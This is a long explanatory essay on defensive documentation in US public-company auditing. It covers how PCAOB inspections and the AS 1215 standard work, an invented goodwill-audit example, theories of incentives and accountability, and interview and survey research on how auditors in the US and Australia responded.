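# Defensive Documentation in Auditing: How Auditors Responded to PCAOB Inspection

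## What PCAOB inspectors examine and why the audit file matters

Defensive documentation is work, or writing about work, that auditors do mainly to avoid criticism from inspectors. In the United States, those inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. They judge an audit largely by reading the auditors' file. Many auditors say they have responded by writing more, completing more checklists and billing more hours, and that their judgment has not always improved. Whether they are right depends partly on what goes into the file and what an inspector can do with it.

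Public companies must hire independent accountants to audit, or examine, their annual financial statements. The accountants test samples of the evidence behind the figures, as the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) explains. The Center is the profession's own policy body, so it is useful on procedure but less neutral on how well auditors perform. The accountants then give a written opinion on whether the statements are fair "in all material respects", which roughly means free of errors big enough to matter to investors. At larger companies they also give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the company's own checks on its accounts. Auditors call the audit of one client for one year an engagement.

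Investors see the audit opinion but not the audit file, or workpapers, which records what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. A file holds plans, memoranda, schedules of figures, letters from banks confirming balances, extracts from contracts, lists of procedures with initials beside each step, and a letter in which management vouches for what it told the auditors.

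Before 2002, the profession largely policed itself. Under its peer-review programme, a competing accounting firm reviewed each firm's practice every three years and could expect to be reviewed in turn. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created the PCAOB to prevent a repeat, as Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* (2026) recounts. This gave the job of checking firms to an outside body that could punish them and had to publish inspection reports.

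### How an inspection runs

The U.S. Code requires the PCAOB to inspect a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. Eleven firms were on the annual schedule at the end of 2020. In 2024 the PCAOB inspected 171 firms and reviewed 803 engagements, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, which considers the programme burdensome.

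Inspectors, not the audit firm, choose which engagements to examine, and they choose most of them based on risk. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* lists the risk factors as economic and industry trends, the size of the client and changes in it, the audit firm and partner, and past inspection results. Inspectors pick the remaining engagements at random so that no partner can be sure of avoiding inspection. According to the Center for Audit Quality, 85 percent of selections at annually inspected firms were risk-based in 2018 and 15 percent were random. In 2019, 71 percent were risk-based and 22 percent were random, while the other 7 percent went to special teams that studied a single topic across several firms. Because most engagements are selected for risk, the sample does not represent a firm's whole practice.

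Inspectors review only selected areas of an audit, usually complex or risky ones such as revenue, loan losses and other estimates. An auditor working on a difficult estimate can therefore guess which pages inspectors are most likely to read.

For each area, the inspectors read the workpapers and interview the people who did the work. They may also talk to the chair of the client's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit. They do not question the client's managers or examine its books. The PCAOB states in its description of its 2026 procedures that an inspection team "has access only to the information that the auditor retained" and the company's public disclosures. The file matters mostly because of this limit. An inspector who doubts a figure cannot test it at the company, but can ask whether the auditor had good enough grounds for accepting it. Those grounds are hard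 to find outside the file. Inspectors can also repeat a piece of work to see whether they get the same result, which is called re-performance, but only as far as the retained papers allow.

When inspectors suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the audit firm and read any further documentation it offers. If they still see a problem, they describe it in a written comment form, and the firm may respond in writing. The staff then evaluates the matter and drafts a report. According to King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), in which the law firm urges auditors to dispute more findings, the audit firm has 30 days to dispute the draft, and the Board may change any finding for any reason before it approves the final version. The audit firm then has another 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a review, and the disputed passages stay out of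 public view in the meantime.

The public portion of the report is Part I, which has three divisions:

- Part I.A covers audits in which, in the inspectors' view, the auditor lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for the opinion when issuing it.
- Part I.B covers other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules, such as failing to assemble a complete file on time.
- Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the rules on auditors' independence from their clients.

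Part I.A identifies clients by letter ("Issuer A"), not by name. A firm's deficiency rate, the figure most people quote, is the share of its inspected audits with at least one Part I.A finding. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that the combined rate at the four largest firms fell from 20 to 8 percent in one year, and expresses doubt that better auditing explains the drop.

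A Part I.A finding concerns the auditor's evidence, so the client's accounts may still be correct. The Center for Audit Quality counts one restatement, a company's correction of its published accounts, among 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025. That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because inspectors cannot see the company's books and often cannot tell whether the accounts were wrong.

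Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control system, which consists of the firm-wide policies, staffing, training and reviews meant to ensure its audits are sound. Inspectors examine that system directly and also look for patterns in the deficiencies they found in individual audits. By law, Part II stays private at first, and the criticisms are never published if the firm fixes the problems to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report.

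The inspection cycle is slow. In an example that PCAOB staff prepared for a 2026 discussion on redesigning inspections, the client's financial year ends on December 31, 2024, and inspectors review the audit between April and August 2025. The report is dated March 31, 2026. The firm then has until March 31, 2027 to address the Part II criticisms, and the staff's target for a decision on whether it succeeded is July 2027. Some past decisions took up to three years after the firm's 12 months ended. By then many of the people who did the audit will have moved to other clients or jobs.

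### What the documentation standard requires

The rules for the file are in the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, an auditing standard that dates from 2004. Its central requirement is that the file contain enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the nature, timing, extent and results of the procedures, as well as the evidence and the conclusions. That auditor must also be able to find out who did the work and who reviewed it, and when. An experienced auditor here means someone with a reasonable understanding of auditing who has studied the client's industry and its accounting and auditing issues.

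The PCAOB adapted this test from government auditing, where outsiders had long reviewed files on work they took no part in. In the appendix to *AS 1215*, it explained that inspectors would now read private firms' files, so the files had to make sense to an inspector. It also gave reasons unrelated to inspection: supervisors need something to review, staff leave and next year's team has to learn what this year's team did, and spoken explanations take time and are sometimes wrong.

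How much auditors should document depends on factors such as the risk of a material misstatement, the importance of the evidence and the amount of judgment involved. Accounting estimates need more documentation than routine checks do. An initialed checklist should generally not be the only evidence that auditors carried out the procedures. Auditors must also keep information on significant issues that contradicts their final conclusion, along with records of how they resolved differences of professional judgment, which can show a reader how the team's views changed.

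Auditors must finish their procedures and reviews before they release the opinion, and they then have 14 days to assemble the final file. The Board cut this period from 45 days in May 2024 as part of AS 1000, a new standard on auditors' general responsibilities. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) gives the reasons: electronic files take less time to assemble, a shorter period leaves less room for improper alteration, and inspectors can start sooner. For firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 public companies in 2024, the new deadline applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. For all other firms, it applies to years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so a small firm with calendar-year clients first has to meet it in early 2027.

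After the deadline, nobody may delete anything from the audit file. Auditors may add material if they mark it with the date, the preparer's name and the reason for adding it. The firm must keep the file for seven years after it releases its opinion. The amended version of the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, which takes effect on December 15, 2026, keeps all of these rules.

### How far "not documented, not done" is true

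In 2003 the PCAOB nearly wrote the auditors' saying "not documented, not done" into the standard. The Board's draft borrowed a rebuttable presumption from California law that work missing from the file had not been done unless the auditor could prove otherwise. Some commenters feared that courts would apply the presumption in lawsuits. Others pointed out that the Board would not accept a spoken explanation alone as proof, so an auditor without written evidence could never rebut the presumption. The Board dropped the term "rebuttable presumption" but kept much of the substance.

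Auditors now have a duty to document their work, so one who did everything else right but wrote nothing down has still broken the standard. If doubts about the work arise after the file's completion date, for instance during an inspection, the auditor must show with "persuasive other evidence" that the team did enough work, obtained enough evidence and reached appropriate conclusions. A spoken account is not enough on its own, though it may clarify other written evidence. If the auditor can show all this, only the record is inadequate, and the auditor considers what to add to the file. Otherwise, the auditor must turn to AS 2901, a separate standard on how to deal with omitted procedures after the opinion has been issued.

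The saying is wrong if taken literally, because auditors can do work without recording it and can sometimes prove that they did. But it is close to right in practice for required work that left no written trace at all, because an auditor's memory alone is not enough proof. The PCAOB told commenters that auditors need not document each conversation or interim conclusion, so a manager who tells junior staff to write everything down is asking for more than the standard requires.

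Some of those commenters had warned that an unqualified duty to document would increase the volume of documentation but not its quality, so the complaint about defensive documentation predates the standard.

### Four failures in one goodwill audit

An invented case helps to separate things that the complaint tends to run together. A manufacturer bought a smaller rival some years ago and paid more than the rival's identifiable assets, less its debts, were worth. Accountants call the excess goodwill. Every year the manufacturer must check whether the acquired business is still worth the amount at which it stands in the books, here $450 million, and write the goodwill down if it is not. Management expects the business to produce $30 million of cash next year, assumes that this will grow by 3 percent a year indefinitely, and discounts future cash at 9 percent. The standard formula divides next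 year's cash by the discount rate minus the growth rate:

30 / (0.09 − 0.03) = $500 million

So there is no write-down. If growth is 2 percent instead, the formula gives 30 / (0.09 − 0.02), or about $429 million, and the company must report a loss of about $21 million. The auditor's main task is to find out whether 3 percent growth is believable.

Suppose first that the auditor accepts management's 3 percent growth rate without evaluating it, checks the arithmetic and initials a line that reads "growth rate evaluated". The opinion then has no support on this point, and a Part I.A finding would be fair.

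Suppose instead that a senior auditor compares the rate with the business's growth over five years and with two industry forecasts, finds them all near 3 percent, and discusses the matter with a valuation specialist by phone, but documents none of this. The conclusion is sound, but an inspector months later finds the same gap in the file that the idle auditor left. If dated emails with the forecasts attached survive, they may serve as persuasive other evidence. If the senior auditor can only describe the work from memory, the firm could well receive the same finding as if the work had not been done.

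Work that is recorded but badly reasoned looks far better on paper. This time the file has a twelve-page memo with names, dates and a reviewer's sign-off. According to the memo, the business has grown by 2 percent a year, forecasters expect 2 percent, and management believes that new products will raise the rate. The memo's author concludes that 3 percent is reasonable, but nobody asked for orders, trial sales or any other sign that customers want the products. An experienced outsider could follow every step, as AS 1215 requires, and would see that the evidence does not support the conclusion. An inspector can catch this too, but only by thinking about the growth rate, not by checking that the memo is complete. The fault is in judgment quality, which is how well auditors weigh evidence and reach conclusions, as distinct from how fully they record them.

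Finally, a team may record more than it needs to. It makes the comparison, reaches a sound conclusion and explains it clearly on one page, but then adds notes of every call with management, screenshots of the whole valuation model and a memo on why it did not consult a second specialist. These additions take hours to prepare and don't help anyone judge whether the business is worth $450 million. They lead to no inspection finding because Part I has no category for excessive documentation.

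More precisely, defensive documentation is audit work or writing that auditors do mainly to avoid an inspection finding, rather than to learn whether the accounts are right. The call notes and screenshots qualify if the team added them with an inspector in mind. So does a second outside valuation that the firm buys only because inspectors criticised a colleague's goodwill audit last year. The twelve-page memo may also qualify if its author set out to defend the 3 percent figure rather than test it.

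The senior auditor's missing page is harder to classify. The auditor might finally write it out of fear of a finding, but the reviewing partner needs it to check the conclusion, and next year's team needs it as a starting point. Whether documentation is defensive depends on the auditor's motive, which auditors seldom record in the file, so a thick file alone doesn't show that anyone was being defensive.

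## Theories of why inspection could reward paperwork over judgment

Recognizing defensive documentation requires some idea of how defensive auditors would behave. Economists who study pay, psychologists who study people under scrutiny, an accounting professor and tax evasion researchers have offered theories that bear on this, but they disagree about what would stop defensive paperwork. An opposing theory is that inspection makes auditors work harder and think better.

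### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Economists call a person who wants work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. In the standard models of the 1980s, the agent had one task, and a stronger reward brought more effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, some of them hard to measure. They used the example of proposals to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that tests capture and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which tests don't capture.

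Suppose the principal can measure the first of two tasks but not the second. The best rate of reward for the first is then

reward = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (1 + risk term)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the principal of a little more effort on the first and second tasks. C₂₂ is how quickly the second task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how quickly it becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of the first. The risk term grows with the agent's dislike of risk and with the error in the measurement.

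If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the more the unmeasured task matters, the smaller the reward for the measured one should be, sometimes even zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. A homeowner can measure lateness but not attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and the builder can move hours freely from care to speed, a builder offered any bonus for speed will spend all the hours on speed. A fixed price works better, provided that builders take some care without a bonus, as the model assumes. Auditors also have reasons to take care without an inspector, such as professional pride and the fear of lawsuits.

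If C₁₂ is negative, doing the measured task makes the other one easier, and the principal should reward the measured task more. In this model, the case for documentation rules therefore depends largely on whether writing up an audit takes time away from thinking about it or helps with the thinking.

Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing about wages. The PCAOB doesn't pay auditors, but its inspection findings can affect what they earn. In *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, Bhaskar reports that US auditors say a finding hurts their pay, promotion and reputation. An inspector can see at once whether a memo exists but has to work much harder to see whether its author weighed the evidence well. On this theory, auditors who expect inspection will put more hours into whatever shows in the file, and their judgment will suffer if hours are short.

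The same model implies that easily measured tasks should go into one job and the others into another. An audit firm can partly separate them by having other staff assemble and check the files, but only the person who judged a growth rate can explain why it seemed believable.

### A partner deciding how to spend an hour

In a hypothetical example of these incentives, each extra hour of work costs an audit partner 0.3, and an inspection finding costs the partner 100 in the same units. There is a 30% chance that inspectors review the audit. If they do, each extra hour spent on documentation lowers the chance of a finding by 2 percentage points.

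An extra hour spent on judgment, such as asking for customer orders to test a forecast, cuts the chance of a finding by only 0.5 percentage points, because little of the improvement shows in the file. But it also cuts the chance of missing a misstatement by 0.2 percentage points, and a missed misstatement costs the partner an expected 100 in lawsuits and lost clients.

| Value to the partner of one extra hour | Documentation | Judgment | Judgment, if inspectors test substance |
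|---|---|---|---|
| From fewer findings | 0.3 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.60 | 0.3 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.60 |
| From fewer missed misstatements | 0 | 0.002 × 100 = 0.20 | 0.002 × 100 = 0.20 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Without inspection, an hour of documentation is worth nothing to the partner and an hour of judgment is worth 0.20, which is less than it costs, so the partner adds neither. With inspection, each is worth more than 0.30. If hours are plentiful, the partner adds both, so the audit improves and the file gets longer. If only one more hour is available, the partner spends it on documentation.

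In the argument so far, inspection has at most wasted an hour, without making anyone's judgment worse. Inspection does harm only if documentation displaces judgment work that the team would otherwise have done. A partner with a fixed budget might well make that swap, because at the same rates, moving an hour from judgment to documentation gains the partner 0.25 and raises the chance of missing a misstatement by 0.2 points. Evidence that auditors write more is therefore not enough to show that audits have got worse.

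More frequent inspection strengthens the bias toward documentation. If the chance of inspection doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, a documentation hour is worth 1.20 and a judgment hour 0.50, so the gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.70. Changing what inspectors look for can reverse the bias. If they test the substance of the work, so that a judgment hour also cuts the chance of a finding by 2 points, that hour is worth 0.80 at the original inspection rate, and the partner chooses it first. Any cut above about 1.3 points is enough to put judgment ahead.

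In practice, each extra hour of documentation also becomes less useful as the file fills up. Once another hour cuts the chance of a finding by less than about 1.2 percentage points, the partner in the original example would rather spend that hour on judgment.

The figures also illustrate the basic argument for having inspectors. The partner counts only the private cost of a missed misstatement. If the misstatement costs investors and everyone else 1,000 altogether, an hour of judgment saves 2, more than six times its price, but the partner doesn't pay for that hour without inspection.

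### Answering for the process or for the result

The partner in the example decides how to spend time, but the expectation of having to justify oneself, which psychologists call accountability, may also change how a person thinks. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of early research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes a 1983 study in which people had to explain their views to someone else. Those who knew that the listener was liberal or conservative shifted their stated positions towards the listener's, and their thinking became no more complex. People who did not know the listener's views did not shift, but they thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections, which Tetlock called pre-emptive self-criticism. In a study that used a murder trial, accountability improved people's handling of the evidence only if they knew about it before they saw the evidence.

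Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research that followed and asked whether accountability alters how people think or "merely what people say they think". Hall (2015) cites their review for the finding that accountability can weaken or strengthen cognitive biases, and also links accountability to squandered resources. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, accountability sometimes led the staff to stress information that suited the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call accountability "more mantra than panacea" in their discussion of US intelligence agencies after the September 11 attacks.

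Auditors know what inspectors want a file to look like, because the PCAOB publishes its standards and findings, but they know much less about what an inspector will think of a particular growth rate. If Tetlock's results carry over, auditors will conform to inspectors' preferences about the form of the file and may think harder about the substance. Knowing from the start that someone may inspect the audit should also encourage careful thought. But that advantage is lost if nobody thinks about how to justify the growth rate until the partner has accepted it.

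Psychologists also distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turned out. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock review experiments that emphasise the benefits of process accountability, though they think this research has blind spots. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability improved judgment in experiments where people had to combine several cues, but they reject the view that it is always better.

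Bhaskar notes that PCAOB inspectors focus on whether the audit complied with the standards rather than whether its result later proved accurate, which suggests that inspection is a form of process accountability. However, Peecher, Solomon and Trotman (2013), in *An accountability framework for financial statement auditors and related research questions*, argue that regulators hold auditors to account mainly for audit outcomes rather than the quality of their judgment processes. They also observe that the system relies on penalties and offers few rewards.

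Both descriptions are partly right. Inspectors evaluate a record of the auditors' process. They don't wait to see whether the client's business grows as forecast, and they don't watch the auditors think. Inspection should therefore improve judgment only to the extent that the record requires auditors to reason, rather than just report that they did. Because excellent work earns no credit, a cautious auditor also has reason to make the documentation adequate in every area before aiming for excellent thinking in any of them.

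### How organisations make themselves auditable

Under the theories so far, auditors could produce needless paperwork while knowing it is needless. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argues that people come to believe in the paperwork. In the 1990s, he introduced the term "audit society" for a world in which organisations reshape themselves so that outsiders can check them. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he asks why organisations keep doing this when the people who have to produce the reports complain about them so much.

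Power's explanation is the audit trail, which is produced in two stages. First, people reduce what they did to simple, standardised records, such as entries on a checklist. Then the organisation adds these up into accounts of its performance, which outsiders may reduce further to scores and rankings. With repetition, people start to treat the results as facts about performance, even if they know how crude the underlying records are. They also get into the habit of producing such records, and start to record things that no rule requires them to. University staff, for example, may think that a ranking undermines what they value and still pay ever closer attention to the data behind it.

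The argument that inspection rewards paperwork over judgment applies well to auditors, though they are usually the ones doing the checking. The initials beside each audit step are a simple record, and the deficiency rate condenses hundreds of judgments about particular audits into one percentage. A partner who at first filled in checklists to satisfy an inspector may come to believe that completing the checklist is what makes an audit good.

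If Holmstrom and Milgrom are right, auditors would cut back on paperwork soon after inspectors stopped penalising gaps in the file. Power's theory predicts that much of the paperwork would remain, because by then it would be part of the firm's templates, its training and its managers' idea of good work. It also predicts that firms would record more than the standard requires.

The theory is weakened by fitting almost any attitude. Auditors who praise the paperwork count as having absorbed its logic, and so do those who resent it but carry on. That a practice persists is also weak evidence that it is mere habit, since useful practices persist too. Power doesn't regard the process as inherently harmful, and argues that records can make a value visible in an organisation when it otherwise wouldn't be. For instance, if auditors are required to note contrary evidence, a manager has something specific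 to ask for when a junior auditor has been too trusting.

### Forced and willing compliance

The last of the four theories, the "slippery slope" framework, concerns the relationship between a regulator and the people it regulates. *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008) proposed it to explain why people pay their taxes. Its two dimensions are power, which is taxpayers' belief that the authorities can detect and punish evasion, and trust, which is their belief that the authorities are benevolent and work for the common good. Either can produce high compliance, but people who comply because of power do so after weighing the costs, while those who comply out of trust feel an obligation. Increasing either one makes the most difference when the other is low.

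Tax audits and taxpayers' trust in the authorities affect each other. Honest taxpayers may take frequent audits or harsh questioning as a sign of distrust, and trust the authorities less. They then feel entitled to look for ways to pay less, the authorities audit more thoroughly, and trust falls again. Audits may also raise honest taxpayers' trust if the authorities visibly catch cheats, but Kirchler and colleagues think that trust is harder to gain than to lose.

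Some evidence from taxpayers supports this account. Kirchler and colleagues cite a field experiment in which the threat of close examination increased compliance among people on low and middle incomes but reduced it among people on high incomes. In *Trust, Power, and Tax Compliance*, questionnaires from 476 self-employed taxpayers supported the main assumptions, although they measured what people said about their compliance rather than what they paid.

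*Public Oversight of Audit Firms* (Dowling, Knechel and Moroney, 2018) and *US Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process* (Johnson, Keune and Winchel, 2019) apply the framework to interviews with auditors, and both describe a climate of forced compliance. In *Debate on Public Audit Oversight enforcement*, a reply to an early version of the first paper, van Buuren and Wong (2016) asked whether the real issue was procedural justice, or the fairness of the regulator's procedures.

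Unlike a tax payment, an audit may be worth less when it is done out of fear, because a regulator can compel only what it can see. An auditor who trusts the PCAOB might ask what would convince a sensible investor, while one who merely fears it might ask what the last inspector criticised. The framework therefore implies, unlike the incentive theory, that auditors might write less defensively if inspectors treated them differently, even if the penalties and tests stayed the same.

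### Why inspection might improve judgment instead

The opposing theory is that auditors are tempted to skip work. Careful work costs money, and most clients' accounts would probably pass without it. An auditor who initials "growth rate evaluated" without evaluating anything may never face any consequences. Inspection, like a tax audit, makes it more likely that the shortcut will cost more than it saves. On this view, many of the extra hours are ones auditors should have worked all along, and some of the complaints reflect auditors' reluctance to work them.

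Deterrence is strongest where auditors expect inspectors to look. Bhaskar predicts that auditors who are short of time will shift their effort towards riskier clients, whose audits inspectors are more likely to choose, and that anxiety about inspection will narrow their attention further. The riskier clients would then get better audits, and the other clients possibly worse ones.

The second half of the opposing theory is that writing down reasons improves them. Someone who must explain why 3 percent growth is believable has to compare management's forecast with past figures and may notice that they don't match. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this pre-emptive self-criticism makes C₁₂ negative. If an hour spent writing the memo reduced the chance of missing a misstatement by the same 0.2 points as an hour of judgment, investors would be no worse off when the partner chose to write.

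This seems plausible when an auditor writes an explanation of a difficult estimate while the question is still open, but much less plausible for screenshots and call notes. Both count as "documentation," so the two sides may often be arguing about different kinds of documents in the same file.

### Observations that would tell defensive work from useful work

More audit hours or longer files after inspections began would fit all of these theories, so other observations are better for telling them apart.

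| What to observe | If the work is mainly defensive | If the work is useful |
|---|---|---|
| When auditors write | After they have settled on the conclusion | While the evidence can still change the conclusion |
| Where the extra hours go | To whatever inspectors criticised recently, even where the accounts carry little risk | To the figures most likely to be wrong, whether or not inspectors will look |
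| Contrary evidence | The file omits it or explains it away | It leads to further tests or harder questions for management |
| Time for judgment | It shrinks as documentation grows | It holds steady or grows |
| Who uses the record | Hardly anyone except inspectors | The reviewing partner and next year's team |
| Re-performance by an independent auditor | The file is complete, but the newcomer often reaches a different conclusion from the same evidence | The newcomer usually reaches the same conclusion |
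| Errors in the accounts | Auditors catch no more of them, and restatements don't fall | Auditors catch more before publication, and fewer restatements follow |

The second row is hard to apply because an auditor trying to satisfy inspectors will often spend the extra hours on the same audits as one trying to find misstatements. Both have reason to concentrate on the riskiest audits. There is stronger evidence that a team is responding to inspectors when it changes its work after a finding on a colleague's audit, although nothing about its own client has changed. Even then, the team may have learned something useful from the finding.

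A cut in inspection, or in what inspectors demand, would provide another test, but its results would be easy to misread. If auditors then write less, they may be dropping defensive work or returning to shortcuts that inspection had deterred. If missed errors don't rise, the paperwork was probably defensive, but if they do, it was useful, even if auditors resented it. If auditors keep writing as much as before, either they find the records helpful or Power is right about habit, and checking whether anyone opens the files would help to show which.

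## What auditors and inspectors say in interviews and surveys

Audit files seldom show why someone added a page, so researchers have asked auditors and, more recently, inspectors. The two groups largely agree on what auditors changed but disagree about how much good it did, and each has an interest in the answer.

### American auditors who felt on trial

For *PCAOB Inspections*, Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter (2019) collected 55 surveys and conducted 20 interviews with auditors of various ranks and firms between 2012 and 2017. They asked how auditors anticipate an inspection, experience it and cope with its consequences, and what the PCAOB's influence means for the profession.

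The auditors saw inspectors as prosecutor, judge and jury, and the researchers built their account around that comparison. In their account, the inspector requests the papers, questions the people who wrote them and delivers a verdict, and a firm that loses goes on probation. The comparison slightly exaggerates the inspectors' power, since firms can ask the SEC for a review, but the PCAOB does write the standards, choose the audits to inspect and approve the findings.

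On the whole, the auditors thought that inspection had improved audits but had also caused problems. Passing inspections had become so important that firms resorted to impression management, or work done to control how they look to an inspector. They also adopted practices the researchers call "functionally stupid", a term from management research for what capable people do once they stop asking why they are doing it. The researchers' examples are excessive documentation and a loss of critical thinking among auditors who treat the job as a series of boxes to tick.

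Audits could get better even as auditors think less critically if inspection affects some auditors differently from others. The worst audits may improve while some of the best get worse, and average quality could rise or fall.

Some of the auditors also said that being a good auditor had come at the expense of being a good accountant. They meant that firms stressed the audit process over technical accounting, such as whether a company should count the revenue from a contract this year or next. This complaint is more worrying than the one about excess paper, because a team that follows every step but misunderstands the accounting rule can produce a complete file and still approve the wrong figure. If the problem is common, it should eventually show up in restatements.

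Westermann and colleagues also found that auditors and inspectors saw risk differently. They suggest this is because inspectors work from the PCAOB's standards, while auditors work from their firm's methodology, which translates those standards into steps. A team that has completed every step will think it has done the audit properly and may take a finding as an attack on its firm's instructions, while the firm's natural response to the finding is to add a step.

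Auditors described stress beyond the usual pressure of budgets and fees, and some thought it was making talented people harder to recruit and keep.

Johnson and colleagues heard similar things in interviews with 20 experienced US auditors. The auditors said wanting a "clean" inspection report had substantially changed audit procedures and quality control. They also questioned parts of the inspection process and what inspectors expected. The researchers concluded that auditors complied because they feared enforcement, not because they shared the PCAOB's view of a good audit.

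These interviews are stronger evidence that some auditors have defensive motives than that the resulting work was useless, because a team can earn a clean inspection report by gathering better audit evidence.

Some participants also weighed the costs of complying against the benefits. Johnson and colleagues infer that auditors might comply less if the costs rose further, but they base this on the slippery slope theory, not on anything the auditors reported doing.

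### Small firms, and partners at large ones

*PCAOB Inspections of Smaller CPA Firms* (Daugherty and Tervo, 2010) surveyed the leaders of firms with 100 or fewer public clients about their first inspection. Leaders of the smallest firms generally said it had harmed many aspects of their practice, while those at the medium and larger firms surveyed viewed it more favourably. Overall, respondents rated the inspection team well but were more critical of the rest of the process.

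*From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a review of 47 studies, describes a survey of 146 respondents in which the larger firms agreed that inspections had improved audit quality, but the smaller ones did not. One likely reason is that much of the cost of an inspection is fixed. A firm with three public clients needs written policies and someone to answer the inspectors, just as a firm with ninety does, but it has far less fee income to pay for them. The smallest firms may also have had more problems to fix.

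The angriest small firms may be missing from these figures. Löhlein points out that surveys about inspectors left out firms that had already stopped auditing public companies. Read, Rama and Raghunandan (2004) interviewed small firms that had stopped, and the firms gave the PCAOB's strict oversight as their reason.

Auditors' views of inspectors also depend on what the inspectors found. Newman and Oliverio (2010) surveyed small firms whose inspection reports contained no deficiencies. Most of these firms called the inspectors knowledgeable, competent and fair, and believed the system improved audits, but more than two-thirds would have preferred an inspection every five years instead of every three.

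Firms with deficiencies were much less happy. Blankley, Kerr and Wiggins (2012) read 1,081 letters that small firms had sent in response to their inspection reports. Most of the firms with deficient engagements disagreed with the findings. They said that their documentation had gaps or that inspectors had misapplied accounting principles, and denied that the audits themselves were bad. Some were presumably like the senior auditor in the goodwill example, who checked the growth rate but wrote nothing down. Others will not have done the work at all, but would have written much the same letter.

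Houston and Stefaniak (2013) asked 107 partners at larger firms to compare PCAOB inspections with internal quality reviews, in which a firm checks its own finished audits. According to Löhlein, a majority thought PCAOB inspectors understood the firm's methodology less well than internal reviewers did and examined fewer areas. The partners also thought inspectors were more intent on finding deficiencies and gave feedback that was less helpful for improving audits.

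An internal reviewer who knows the firm's methods can probably tell more easily whether a missing page matters. But partners' approval of a reviewer is weak evidence that the reviewer is good. Under the old peer-review system, 85 percent of firms in one of the profession's programmes and 76 percent in another considered their reviewers fair, but Lennox and Pittman later found that firms were more likely to change reviewers after a bad review.

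### Checklists in Australia

The clearest description of firms making paperwork compulsory comes from Australia. In 2012 and 2013, Dowling and colleagues interviewed four regulators and 11 partners at the four largest firms and some mid-sized ones. Most or all of them dealt with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which inspects auditors there. The partners thought ASIC had become less collaborative and more coercive, and said their firms had responded by requiring more checklists, partly to make compliance easier to see.

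Some partners worried that firms were changing their audits to reduce inspection risk, the risk that an inspection will harm the auditor or the firm, and not necessarily to improve the audits. Robyn Moroney, one of the researchers, explains the problem in *Regulator's tough love is a slippery slope*, a 2018 article published by the business school at Moroney's own university, Monash. Auditors would tell ASIC that they had questioned what the client told them, and ASIC would ask how it could know that if they hadn't written it down.

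ASIC was asking for a record of the auditors' reasoning, and a checklist with a tick beside "assumptions challenged" doesn't record any. The firms may have chosen checklists because a head office, like a regulator, can easily confirm that hundreds of teams have completed a form, but not that they have thought hard about their clients. If so, some of the box-ticking came from how firms manage their own staff, and a request from ASIC for better reasoning might not have produced it.

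Partners also complained that ASIC's demands kept shifting, and that its inspectors examined different areas from the ones it had called risky. Unpredictable inspections are harder to prepare for, which could encourage auditors to do sound work everywhere or, equally, to document everything. Moroney feared a different distortion, in which auditors pay too much attention to details and to clients with the risks ASIC has singled out, and neglect clients with other risks.

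Partners accused the Australian regulator, ASIC, of needing to find something wrong at every inspection, which it denied. In October 2017, its chairman, Greg Medcraft, called the quality of Australian auditing "appalling". Moroney thought such headlines unhelpful but accepted that some concerns about some audits could be legitimate. Moroney credited ASIC with moving from counting documentation errors towards examining auditors' judgments. By mid-2018, partners and ASIC staff had held three round tables. The partners remained wary, so auditors may take some time to adjust their work after a regulator changes its methods.

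### Estimates that nobody can check exactly

Auditors need judgment most when they audit estimates. In *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they audit figures such as fair values and write-downs. Standards allow several approaches, including making an independent estimate, but the auditors overwhelmingly chose to check the details of management's estimate.

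For the goodwill example, this would mean checking the $30 million of cash against a budget, tracing the 9 percent discount rate to a specialist's report and confirming the arithmetic. Each item might pass without anyone asking whether a business with falling orders can grow by 3 percent forever. The auditors themselves described similar problems, saying that auditors missed conflicts between an estimate and other company data or outside conditions, and relied too heavily on specialists to question the critical assumptions.

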